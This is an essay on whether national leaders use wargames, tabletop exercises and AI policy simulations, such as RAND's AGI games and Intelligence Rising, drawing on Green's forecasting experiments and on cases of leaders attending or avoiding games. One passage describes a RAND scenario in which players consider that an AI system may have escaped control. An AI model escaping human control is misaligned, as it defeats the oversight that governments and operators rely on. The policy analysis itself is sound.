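# Would National Leaders Use Strategic Games and Simulations to Decide AI Policy?

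## What strategic games are and what it means for a leader to use one

A strategic game is an exercise in which people in assigned roles, such as prime minister, defence minister or head of an AI company, make decisions about a developing situation and face the consequences. The practice began in the Prussian army, where two officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, wrote rules in the 1820s for representing battlefield manoeuvres. They called the result Kriegsspiel, or wargame. Most armed forces later copied it. Businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations now run games as well, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017).

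In *Defense Analysis* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguished games from military exercises and from modelling and simulation. Games centre on people's decisions, including subjective or plainly irrational ones. Military exercises move real forces and equipment, while modelling and simulation mostly produce numbers.

Some strategic games are now about advanced AI. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers have developed since 2018, teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A session lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Intelligence Rising*, a project page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists five versions of the game, including an educational board game and a free-form role play for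 AI researchers and high-level decision-makers. The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulations on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

A game about AI policy is different from a game in which AI systems play, advise the players or judge the outcome. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of the second kind, in which six people worked with AI assistants through a geopolitical crisis that was not about AI policy.

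### A tabletop exercise from briefing to debrief

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through how they would respond to a scenario. On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to respond to a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not release the details at the time, which is normal practice, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). It has since posted the scenario on its page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

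The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes the standard American pattern for such a session, briefly in *Exercise Descriptions* and at length in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Planning meetings held well beforehand set the objectives and then the scenario. On the day, a facilitator, who runs the game and leads the discussion, describes an emergency and the events leading up to the simulated present, and reminds everyone that nobody will be blamed for a wrong decision. Problems then arrive one at a time, as a written message, a mock telephone call or a video. In a game about an AI incident, players might first learn that a hospital's diagnostic system has begun returning altered results. They work out who must act, whom they must tell and what existing plans and legal powers allow. Their decisions affect what happens next in the scenario.

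At the end, the group discusses what went well and badly. The organisers then write an after-action report, which describes what happened and what should change, and lists corrections that someone is supposed to follow up. The UK Ministry of Defence advises keeping a log of lessons throughout play, because people have forgotten them by the end.

FEMA also recognises a more basic tabletop, in which the group works through a list of problems in a fixed scenario. The players' decisions have no effect, so this is a structured discussion rather than a strategic game. NATO makes a similar distinction for wargames, in which players must make decisions, face friction from the game's mechanics and get feedback. Because "tabletop exercise" covers both versions, we can't tell from a report that a minister attended one whether the minister decided anything.

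### The main kinds of game and their cost in time

Many emergency exercises follow a script. In the larger ones, controllers work from a prepared list of events that keeps the players within set bounds, and the outcome is fairly predictable. Rex Brynen, a political scientist at McGill University who advises the Canadian military on wargaming, wrote about such exercises in War Room (2020), the online journal of the US Army War College. He considers them good for acquainting officials with an issue and with each other, and for practising skills, but weaker for thinking hard about a policy. Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* estimates that a tabletop exercise typically takes four to eight hours. A full-scale exercise, which may send people and equipment into the field, requires the most planning and training time of the types in FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*.

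A seminar game leaves more to the players. They receive a scenario, discuss it, choose a course of action and then see the scenario updated to reflect their choice. Brynen values the format because it gives people time to reflect. But its slow pace usually limits it to a few turns, so players see little of how one choice leads to another, and an opponent has few chances to adapt. Some seminar games need substantial preparation and a day or more of play, which makes them hard to repeat. RAND's Day After method is close to this format. Participants advise on a crisis over two turns and may then ask what governments should have done beforehand.

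In a matrix game, a player announces an action and gives several specific reasons why it would succeed. Anyone may offer reasons why it would fail. After a short, timed debate, the adjudication step determines what follows from the move, and all players must accept the outcome in later turns. For example, someone playing a trade minister might ban the export of AI chips and argue that allies will follow, and the player representing an ally can explain why they will not. The format needs few rules, and a session is short enough to repeat with other players or another starting point. However, a matrix game can support only fairly simple models of, say, an economy or a military campaign, and it depends heavily on an experienced facilitator.

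In a wargame, the players face an opponent who responds. William McCarty Little, a US naval officer, wrote in 1912 that the power of wargames lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". The classic Prussian layout has three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires. The umpires tell each side only what they think its intelligence would have reported. They may decide outcomes by fixed rules and dice, by their own judgement, or by rules they can overrule.

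The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used a version of this between 1942 and 1945 to study German submarine attacks on convoys. Players commanding the escort ships saw the board only through a screen that limited their view. The first games led to the theory, which proved correct, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships and using them as cover. The Navy might otherwise have looked for them outside the convoy.

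Preparing and playing a wargame can take anywhere from a few hours to several months. At ten in the morning on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff asked the designer Mark Herman for a game of the crisis. Herman adapted his own commercial board game, and play began by three that afternoon. A British Army game in 1905 ran for five months. GAO found that the Pentagon's games ranged from a few people at a table for a few hours to events with hundreds of participants and months of planning.

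### Teaching the players and informing others

Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College wrote in 1966 that a game works better when its designer picks one main objective, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for making decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence calls these purposes "learning" and "discovery", and adds that the distinction is not rigid. The Western Approaches unit did both, analysing enemy tactics and training officers about to go to sea.

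Sebastian Bae, a RAND analyst who teaches at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to well-known disease exercises in War Room. He classes Dark Winter, a 2001 game about a bioterrorist attack, as analytical because it produced findings about the shortage of vaccine and the great difficulty of coordinating a response across levels of government. He classes Clade X and Event 201, two pandemic exercises from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as educational because their purpose was to teach senior leaders about responding to an outbreak.

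Whether a minister needs to attend a game in person depends on its purpose. A learning game teaches only the people who play it, so if a minister sends a deputy, only the deputy is better prepared. A minister who misses a discovery game can still read its findings in a report.

Colonel Ken Gilliam, then director of strategic wargaming at the Army War College, doubts that reports are enough, arguing in *War Room* that reading a report or hearing testimony differs from direct experience, even synthetic experience. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) suggests that the brain handles a game more like lived experience than like a novel or a film because players take responsibility for their choices and bear some of the consequences. The evidence for this is thin. It comes partly from an experiment in which students read either a plain or a suspenseful account of how George Washington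 became the first US president. Those who read the suspenseful one took longer to confirm that he did. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much", and the experiment tested reading rather than playing a game.

Written findings have a different weakness, because another group given the same scenario will choose differently, and dice or other chance events add further variation. A single run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore recommends running a game several times, with different players or starting conditions, before drawing firm conclusions. It prefers to use games to raise questions rather than settle them.

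### Whose decisions a game can reveal

A national leader is a sitting head of state or government, or a cabinet minister. Someone who has left such a post is a former leader. A principal is the head of a ministry, an agency or a central bank. Most ministers are therefore both national leaders and principals, but a central bank governor is only a principal. A senior official is a high-ranking civil servant, military officer or political appointee who advises leaders but does not make the final decision.

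Publicity for a game tends to obscure these differences in rank. Gilliam reviewed the players in Event 201, held in October 2019, and found leading figures in their fields but almost nobody whose government post gave them the power to decide. The closest to an exception was Rear Admiral Stephen Redd, who coordinated preparedness work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Only one player in Clade X, Congresswoman Susan Brooks, was part of the US government at the time. RAND includes "policymakers" in the audience for its AGI games, but the word can mean anyone from a junior desk officer to a cabinet minister.

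Advisers can reveal a good deal in a game, such as gaps in a plan or options nobody had considered. However, their choices are weak evidence of what a leader would choose, because they do not face the leader's risks, such as losing an election. Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College points out that elected and appointed officials weigh benefits and drawbacks up to a horizon of their own, perhaps an election or a budget deadline. A leader who faces voters in one year can see only drawbacks in a precaution whose benefits arrive in five.

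Leaders also have their own plans to defend. The UK Ministry of Defence recounts a business case in which the arms manufacturer FMC commissioned a wargame on a possible merger with a division of General Dynamics. The staff who played it concluded that a different merger would serve the company better. FMC's chief, who had spent two years on the original idea, had them repeat the game several times with different assumptions before he accepted the answer. When he asked why no one had told him the merger was a bad idea, an employee replied that it had been his idea. Someone who watched only the staff play would have misjudged what the company was about to do.

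### Five forms of use

The statement that a leader "used" a game can mean any of five things:

- A leader is briefed on it. In February 2022 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense set standards for analysis that goes to the Secretary, and GAO counts wargames among the work they cover.
- A leader's staff play it. In January 2020 officials at Canada's agriculture department played a series of games on African swine fever, a lethal disease of pigs, with support from their senior leaders.
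- The leader plays it. Admiral Max Horton, who commanded the Western Approaches, took the tactical unit's course himself, though he was a military commander and not a national leader.
- A decision is traced to it. Britain reworked its plans for moving an army to France after the 1905 game, which Major General J. M. Grierson ran.
- It is repeated by rule. A standing instruction from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff directs the Joint Staff to run a recurring series, the Globally Integrated Wargame.

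A game's effect on a decision is the hardest of these to establish. Grierson's game offers better evidence than most because its result was specific and alarming. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. One of the game's architects made sure that Parliament heard about it, and new plans followed. Yet organisations that believe in games tend to claim too much for them. The UK Ministry of Defence also credits this game with the Entente Cordiale between Britain and France, which the two countries had signed in April 1904, the year before Grierson began.

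The five forms are separate, and a leader can act on a game without having played it. In March 1998 the White House ran a wargame on biological terrorism. President Clinton called a special cabinet meeting on the subject for 10 April and then asked Congress for an extra $294 million for counterterrorism. Perla and McGrady, who retell the episode from a book on biological weapons, do not report that Clinton took part in the game. The game contributed to a presidential decision, but how much is unknown, and they do not give it sole credit. Clinton had also read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, which alarmed him so much that he asked intelligence experts to assess it.

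Staff can also play a game whose lessons never reach their superiors. In July 2004, emergency planners in New Orleans worked through a fictional Hurricane Pam and identified many of the problems that Hurricane Katrina caused in August 2005. McGrady writes in War Room that the lessons went unlearned partly because it was a planning game that did not involve the leadership. Requiring regular games would not by itself ensure that lessons reach leaders, since GAO notes that a Pentagon office that sponsors a wargame can use the results at its own discretion.

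## Deciding whether a game suits the question

A minister deciding an AI policy question can ask officials for a briefing, experts for a forecast or analysts for computer model results. Each of these takes less of the minister's time than a game, so a game is worth the extra time only if it provides something the others can't.

### What models and expert panels miss

In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), Edward Parson, then at Harvard's school of government, examined formal models and expert panels, the two methods governments mostly relied on for advice about climate change. Formal models are good at calculating the consequences of a choice and how uncertain they are. But their builders must decide beforehand which question to ask, so a model is little help while people still disagree about what the problem is. Expert panels are good at drawing together what specialists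 already know, but they tend to keep to options already on the agenda. A panel that reports to several governments will also hesitate to guess how one of them might behave, because the guess may offend someone in the room.

Both methods are weak on what Parson calls strategic uncertainty, which arises when the result of a policy depends on how a few powerful parties respond. For example, the effect of an American carbon tax depends on the response of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. An economist can estimate the total response of millions of buyers and sellers in a market, but has to guess what four or five governments or companies are thinking when each has its own plans. In a game, separate people make those choices, and their combined choices determine the outcome.

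Parson's British example is a 1990 simulation of a plan to create internal markets in the National Health Service. The players who held the new purchasing budgets came under financial pressure and pushed hospitals to lower the quality of care. Nobody had anticipated that the new bodies would need to negotiate measures of quality in advance.

Parson was more sceptical about using games to teach. His chapter from the same year, *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, assessed four purposes for games, according to the summary in A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), a blog post on simulation games. He thought games unsuitable for most experiments, because designers can't repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He saw the most value in using them to prompt new ideas, and promise in using them to combine technical and political knowledge. Instructing decision-makers was "much more problematic",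 since it assumes that the designers have understood the essence of the problem and that nothing the players understand better than the designers matters more in practice. A game that teaches ministers how an AI crisis unfolds makes those assumptions about a kind of crisis with few precedents.

### Ideas that would not occur to one person

The economist Thomas Schelling made a simpler argument in a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. He argued that a game can expose players to moves they would not have thought of themselves, because other players have different aims. Nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling also wrote that games hold people's attention and let players try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, but he did not think these advantages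 decisive, since careful analysis could in principle reach the same results.

Parson retells one of Schelling's examples. During a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which aircraft can also burn.

Schelling's argument is about a person working alone, so it doesn't show that a game is needed. A colleague who objects to a draft plan also has ideas that its author lacks. In a game, unlike in a meeting, the colleague can act on the objection and the author then has to deal with the result. But a game helps only to the extent that the players think differently from one another. Perla and McGrady warn of "the sanitary fantasy", in which designers leave out whatever they would rather not imagine. Someone designing a game about the Iraq war would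 have included alliances and insurgents, but probably not the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which changed how the Arab world saw the United States. Even expert teams playing the enemy have the blind spots of their own worldview.

Perla and McGrady's own argument for games is about their effect on players, for whom playing resembles lived experience. Players have to act, so they must reason as if the situation were real, whereas a reader can leave open whether to believe a story. Having to keep up a role in front of other people strengthens the effect. Perla and McGrady think some of the sense of responsibility this creates lasts after the game ends.

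They expect this to matter most for improbable disasters, which officials often dismiss as not worth the cost of preparing for. Players who have been through one in a game will probably think more about the consequences and less about the odds. Whether that improves their judgement depends on how likely the disaster is. If the threat really is negligible, a minister who has stopped thinking about probability will waste money preparing for it.

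### Green's comparison of role play with expert forecasts

The main experimental evidence comes from *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), by Kesten Green of Victoria University of Wellington. Green begins with a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, whose executives played the managers of rival generators in a series of trading simulations. The executives behaved so differently from how they expected the real companies to behave that they ignored the results. A manager at the company later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

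Green tested the idea on six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay dispute, a protest by artists over government support and an argument within a steel company about investment. Everyone received a written description of the conflict and a list of possible decisions, one of which the real parties had taken. People with no special knowledge and 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, chose the decision they thought most likely. Other participants, mostly university students, each took a role and acted out the conflict in a group until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green then counted how often each method matched the real decision.

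| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company's policy | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

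The role-play figures come from 158 groups with 933 players. The game theorists made 99 forecasts, and the people using unaided judgement made 207. Role play was the most accurate method in every conflict except the drug company's. In that case all the players were board members and nobody represented the company's customers or the regulator, so there was little interaction to simulate. *Role Play Works*, a follow-up article, reports average accuracy in the other five conflicts of 61% for role play, 28% for game theorists and 27% for untrained students using unaided judgement.

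*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts, with similar results. Role play was right 62% of the time, game theorists 31% and students using their own judgement 32%.

One likely reason is that having a role changes how people judge a situation. Green cites an experiment in which participants read the same papers about a legal dispute and estimated a fair settlement. Those who knew beforehand whether they would represent the complainant or the defendant interpreted the papers in favour of their own side. The parties to a real dispute have the same bias, which an outside expert lacks.

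There is less independent evidence than the totals suggest, because J. Scott Armstrong had collected 119 of the 158 role-play results for earlier research, and 83 of the 158 came from the drug case. In his commentary on the experiment, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argues that its design favoured the game theorists and that the true advantage of role play is probably larger, but he was judging a study that rested partly on his own data.

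The conflicts were also small enough for students to act out in about an hour, unlike an international crisis with dozens of agencies and years of history. The experiment supports Parson's claim about predicting how a few parties will respond. It didn't test Schelling's claim that games can produce ideas nobody had thought of, because every participant chose from a list that contained the right answer.

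A quicker method achieved part of the gain in accuracy. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who used structured analogies, systematically comparing a conflict with similar past ones, were right 45% of the time. A government with no time for a game could start with structured analogies.

### Whether leaders play like students

If students can predict how nurses and hospital managers will settle, perhaps a government can learn how ministers would behave without involving them. Green's thesis gives this some support, since neither expertise nor collaboration appeared to affect accuracy. Experts had expected experts to do better than students whatever the method.

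Two details of the 2002 experiment suggest the same conclusion. In the steel case, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" in eight groups and assigned it at random in the other nine. Each set of groups produced five correct forecasts. In the nurses' dispute, ten of the players had relevant experience, for example as union negotiators, managers or mediators. Their two groups had still not settled after an hour and a half, while most student groups took an hour or less. When Green asked how the dispute would have ended, both groups chose the right answer. Two groups are far too few to establish anything about accuracy, but their slower bargaining suggests that experience may change how a game proceeds even when it does not change the result.

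Early nuclear games at RAND produced a much larger difference between players. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematics and social science divisions each built a Cold War game in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The article attributes this restraint mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. But because the two groups played different games, we can't separate the effect of the players' training from the effect of the games' design.

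A better comparison uses the same game with different players. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has done this with a crisis game about new technologies and nuclear threats, described in its *International Crisis War Game* (2020). Players from government, the armed forces, industry and academia play members of a national security cabinet. The organisers wanted to compare behaviour across countries and cultures, and had run the game around the world for two years before its first online session in May 2020.

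These studies were not designed to compare sitting ministers with students, so they provide only indirect evidence about ministers. Green's results suggest that a stand-in is good enough when the interests attached to a role largely determine what its holder will do, as in a pay dispute. They provide little evidence about decisions that depend on one leader's appetite for risk, promises to voters or distrust of a particular company, because a role sheet doesn't include these things. For such decisions, the leader, or someone who knows the leader very well, has to play.

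### The case against games

At RAND in 1964, Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones debated the worth of crisis games in drafts they circulated by internal mail. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Parson lists the complaints that critics had made since the 1960s, including exaggerated claims, arbitrary assumptions, poor documentation and a lack of peer review.

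A single run remains weak evidence. Hoover Institution researchers recommend looking for patterns across many games. In Green's steel case, 10 of the 17 groups reached the real decision, so a manager who had watched only one group would have had about a four in ten chance of seeing the wrong answer. Repetition is a good remedy for short role plays but a poor one for elaborate games with senior players, which Perla and McGrady describe as difficult to repeat and even to record properly.

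Players also know that nobody will die. Some become bolder because "it's only a game". Parson notes that others reject the premise, withhold information or play to strengthen their real-life position. Green's students had no stake in the disputes either and still did better than the experts, so artificiality does not make the results worthless. But we can't assume the same for decisions about war, where fear and responsibility matter far more than in a pay negotiation.

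The vividness that Perla and McGrady value can also convince players of something false. Their example is Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Perla and McGrady consider that rate far too high, and it made the epidemic virtually unstoppable. The former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said that the country was unprepared. Organisers of other exercises later applied some of the same assumptions to different diseases. Parson cites a more alarming case, in which the director of a US Air Force game concluded that America could use nuclear weapons selectively to force concessions from the Soviet Union without starting a general nuclear war.

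Parson replies that leaders already draw confident lessons from vivid historical events and from their own careers, which are also tiny samples, and that a game at least lets them replay the problem under other conditions. He also relies on a long, critical debriefing, in which players and designers ask which results depended on the set-up and which would hold outside it. This may catch a bad inference, but it would not have corrected the transmission rate in Dark Winter unless someone in the room knew the epidemiology. Specialists need to check factual assumptions before play starts. If sponsors or superiors deliberately distort a game, a debriefing they control is unlikely to correct it.

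Games about technology can also diverge from what later happens. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (1975), by Thomas Brown and Edwin Paxson, compared old RAND planning games with later events. The main reasons for the differences were policy changes and technical developments that nobody had foreseen, too few choices for players, and the unrealistic speed with which players introduced and retired weapons. All four could easily affect a game about AI, and unforeseen technical developments are the most likely to do so.

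The most practical objection is that wargaming's advocates have not shown it to be faster, better or cheaper than the planning tools governments already have. Stephen Downes-Martin, writing in War Room about disasters other than war, calls this the most important barrier to its use.

Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts of a conflict would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of them spent writing the description. Ten forecasts by game theorists would take about as long. In 1964, RAND researchers judged the cost of crisis games to be moderate compared with other research techniques. These estimates do not account for a minister's time, which is scarcer than a student's.

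Green's work shows that role play can forecast decisions better than expert opinion. Downes-Martin's objection concerns planning, and the right test of it would give similar teams the same problem, have some play a game and others plan as usual, and compare the plans. Parson argues that when the stakes are high and the established methods are weak, a plausible new method deserves a trial. He admits that this argument alone would equally support consulting oracles, and that games on global environmental problems had so far produced real but modest insights. Downes-Martin's objection about planning therefore remains unanswered, and governments have good reason to start with short, cheap games.

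### Why RAND rehearses AGI crises

RAND's reason for running games on AGI depends on a prediction about how governments will behave. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that AGI's effects could be very large but are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through responses to crises and incidents. Even without knowing which ones will come, officials can prepare by working out what information, capabilities and plans they would need. Smith and colleagues cite Parson's chapter for the view that games suit problems whose important factors people do not yet understand.

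The argument is sound within limits, because a game only has to reveal gaps that several different crises would expose, not predict the next crisis. The argument would be weaker if governments legislated first, although people would also need practice using the new laws. The danger is that officials become well prepared only for the scenarios RAND happened to write.

### A decision about blocking a powerful model

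Suppose that in December 2026 an AI company tells a government that it will release a new model in two weeks. The company's tests suggest that the model can break into well-defended computer networks, but the company believes its safeguards will stop customers from using it that way. A foreign competitor is two months behind and plans to release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall. The cabinet can block the company's release, delay it, attach conditions or let it go ahead.

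A game could help the cabinet see whose agreement it needs. The players might represent the prime minister, the security and economy ministers, the government's AI testing body, the company, an allied government and the foreign competitor. They might find that the economy minister will accept a delay but not a ban, or that a ban achieves little unless the ally hosting the company's servers joins in. Asking a lawyer is a cheaper way to find out whether the government has the power to block a release. But it is harder to look up what each party would want in return for its consent, and bargaining in a game can reveal this.

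The cabinet could also learn what information it lacks. In one RAND scenario, players had to respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They wanted above all to know who was responsible, because they favoured mobilising against China if it had launched the attack, but wanted its help with containment if an AI system had escaped control. They also asked which systems they could shut down without shutting down everything. The game couldn't answer these questions, but it produced a list that officials could work on before any attack. For the release decision, a similar list might include whether outside experts have tested the model without its safeguards, and whether the company could withdraw it after release.

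The reactions of rivals are the part of the problem closest to Green's experiments, because a few parties with a great deal at stake are responding to each other. Several groups should play the game. If the foreign competitor brings its release forward in eight games out of ten, the cabinet should prepare for that, although the result does not mean the probability is 80%. The results depend heavily on the role descriptions. Green could ask the chief negotiator in the nurses' dispute whether the written account was accurate, but a government is unlikely to get the same help from a foreign AI company.

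A game can't show what the model can do. If the scenario states that the model can disable a hospital's network, the players will work on responding to that, but the cabinet will learn nothing about the model that the scenario's author didn't already know. Testers have to find out what it can do by working with the model itself. A game also can't establish how likely serious harm is. Ten groups may all suffer an attack because the author wrote one into the scenario. The estimate has to come from test results, records of past incidents and forecasters, who may still disagree.

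Officials can still use a game to find out how much the technical answer matters. They could run it once with a model that defeats only weak defences and once with a model that also defeats strong ones. If the players delay the release both times, the cabinet may not need to wait for more precise tests before it acts. If they allow the weaker model but block the stronger one, the decision depends on the test results, so a short delay to obtain them is easier to justify.

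The best time for this game would have been several months earlier. Parson considers such methods unsuitable for direct advice on a decision authorities are about to make, because players think more freely when the problem is some distance from their immediate responsibilities. With two weeks left, the security and economy ministers would already have positions to defend, and so would the officials playing them.

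## Getting decision-makers to take part

A game on AI policy is most useful months before a decision is due, but that is also when a minister has the least reason to attend. Sharon Weiner of American University told a US Senate subcommittee in 2021 that Jimmy Carter was the only president to have accepted an invitation to take part in a nuclear weapons drill. The others had all sent someone else, according to the journalist Walter Pincus in *Can Congress Require the President to be More Involved in Nuclear Drills?* Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, was reluctant to take part in a game at a 2014 summit on nuclear security.

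It is easier to show that leaders stay away from games than to explain why. Most of the evidence is testimony, some of it from former ministers and officials, and much of it from people who run games and want more leaders to attend.

### Lack of time

Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, draws on his two years in senior policy posts at the Pentagon. He writes that most civilian leaders in national security rarely or never take part in strategic simulations because they always have too much other work. In strategic wargames, a colonel or someone more junior often plays the senior civilian.

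The obvious way to get leaders to take part is to shorten the game. John Curry, a lecturer at Bath Spa University who writes about wargaming, recommended this to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in April 2021 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). He suggested leaving long, scripted exercises to staff and giving leaders a game of 90 minutes to two hours that consists almost entirely of decisions. The Pentagon also limited the time it asked of leaders for Ivy League, a nuclear war exercise in March 1982. Before the exercise, it invited senior decision-makers to a three-hour seminar on a Saturday morning, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents. The deputy defence secretary asked President Reagan to watch half an hour of the exercise itself.

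Senior leaders can also get decision-makers to make time by insisting on it. When the Pentagon revived wargaming in 2015 and 2016, Deputy Secretary Bob Work took a personal interest, and the leadership insisted that decision-makers make room for it. Josh Jones, an army analyst, warned in War on the Rocks' *Play On* that the next set of leaders might not see the point. Congress has tried to make attendance depend less on one leader's enthusiasm. A House committee's draft would have required every president to join a large nuclear exercise in the first year of each term. Anderson describes the weaker requirement that became law for fiscal year 2022. For a decade, the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must take part in an annual exercise, but the law only encourages senior White House staff to attend.

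Ministers find time for matters that affect their reputations, so a shorter game mainly helps attract those who already see some reason to attend. The remaining obstacles explain why many ministers don't see a reason to.

### Fear of looking ignorant

Leaders may reasonably worry that playing in front of colleagues will show how little of the detail they know. *Your Boss, Players and Sponsor* (2019), a paper on managing the people who can derail a wargame, cites research on specialists who move into administrative leadership and later return to their old work. They tend to perform worse than before, even after some time back in the job. A minister who was once an expert may therefore be out of practice, and many ministers were never experts in the subject they now run.

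Few politicians would admit to avoiding an exercise because they fear making mistakes, so the evidence comes from organisers. Deborah Higgins, head of the Emergency Planning College, which trains people for the UK Cabinet Office, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that people must be able to make mistakes in an exercise without fear. Viscount Thurso, a member of the committee, said that admitting failure is the last thing anyone in government does.

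Preparing leaders in private helps get them to take part. A month before the Ivy League exercise, Reagan's aide Thomas Reed was concerned that the president had not yet received a full briefing on the American nuclear war plan. Reed called the briefing "absolutely essential", according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, and Reagan received it three days before the exercise began. Reed said it was needed for the country's safety and to help Reagan understand the exercise, but a private briefing also spares a president from asking basic questions in public.

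Organisers can also limit what they ask of a leader. In Curry's example of a cyberattack, a technician deals with the attack and needs the manager to say only how much money is available and how quickly to respond. In a game about AI, a minister has to decide whether to delay a model's release and who will tell the public, but need not explain how the model works.

### Fear of leaks and headlines

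In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic and exposed weaknesses in the country's plans. The government did not publish the results at the time, and they eventually leaked. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, explained the secrecy to the committee at a second hearing, in June (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). He said that after a terrorism exercise, officials cannot immediately announce the gaps they have found, because an attacker could use them.

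Players may also have to account for their own moves. The BBC's *Hunt recounts 'traumatic experience' of pandemic simulation* (Triggle, 2023) reports that Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary during Cygnus, told the public inquiry into Covid-19 about a "traumatic experience" in the exercise. He testified in June 2023, when he was chancellor of the exchequer. The scenario required Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed. Many patients would die, but their nurses could save more lives elsewhere. Hunt refused. The episode shows that a minister may have to explain a move in a game seven years later, but not that publicity keeps ministers away, since Hunt told the story himself.

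Even inside government, a wider readership can make players cautious. In *Gaming the System*, Pettyjohn and Shlapak (2016) discussed a Pentagon plan to store the results of all its wargames in one repository and use them more directly in budgeting. They feared that players would become less willing to criticise existing plans, and that organisers would exaggerate their findings to justify the game. They recommended funding games in series, so that no single game has to produce a big result.

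O'Donnell would deal with the problem of leaks by fixing the weakness first and publishing afterwards. After one exercise on a Mumbai-style attack, officials changed the rules that kept ambulance workers away from the injured, and they could then announce the change. He added that if a government never publishes its response, there is a great risk that nothing has happened. A promise of temporary confidentiality is therefore better than permanent secrecy, though no organiser can guarantee that a player won't talk.

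### Unwillingness to reveal a position

Heads of government have another reason to stay out of a game: an adversary might learn from it. Cold War presidents sat in on nuclear exercises but by tradition did not play the president, to avoid revealing how they would respond in a real crisis, according to the Star Tribune. Carter was the exception. He may have authorised a simulated retaliatory launch in Ivory Item, an exercise the Joint Chiefs of Staff designed to familiarise him with the procedures for nuclear war, the National Security Archive reports. Carter had trained in physics and worked with nuclear submarines, so he had less reason than most presidents to fear looking ignorant.

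In Ivy League, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president and former CIA head Richard Helms played the vice president, while Reagan agreed to watch. Secrecy may not have been the only reason for using a stand-in, because Reagan strongly disliked the idea of having to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A stand-in keeps the president's intentions secret, but as Weiner told the senators, it also means a president may face a nuclear crisis without ever having practised for one.

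A serving cabinet member may take part in a game if it is secret enough. In 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was a lead player in Proud Prophet, a Pentagon game about war with the Soviet Union. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs followed standard policy, and the simulated conflict escalated until the first nuclear exchanges had killed half a billion people. Four decades later, most of the report remained classified, and the National Security Archive could not determine whether Weinberger had briefed Reagan on it.

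Some leaders want to be seen taking part in exercises. Vladimir Putin oversaw Russian nuclear exercises in 2017 and 2019 and again in February 2022, just before the invasion of Ukraine. Russia launched real missiles in these exercises, and the publicity around them suggests that they were partly a warning to other countries. A government that wants an honest test of its leader's judgement needs to hold the exercise in private.

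In domestic policy, the equivalent danger is a choice that voters would hold against a minister. Hunt's refusal in Cygnus is an example, but it was still useful because it led him to recommend that clinicians close to the front line, rather than politicians in Westminster, make such decisions. To learn from a refusal, an organiser has to leave time to ask the player who should decide instead.

### Dislike of speculation

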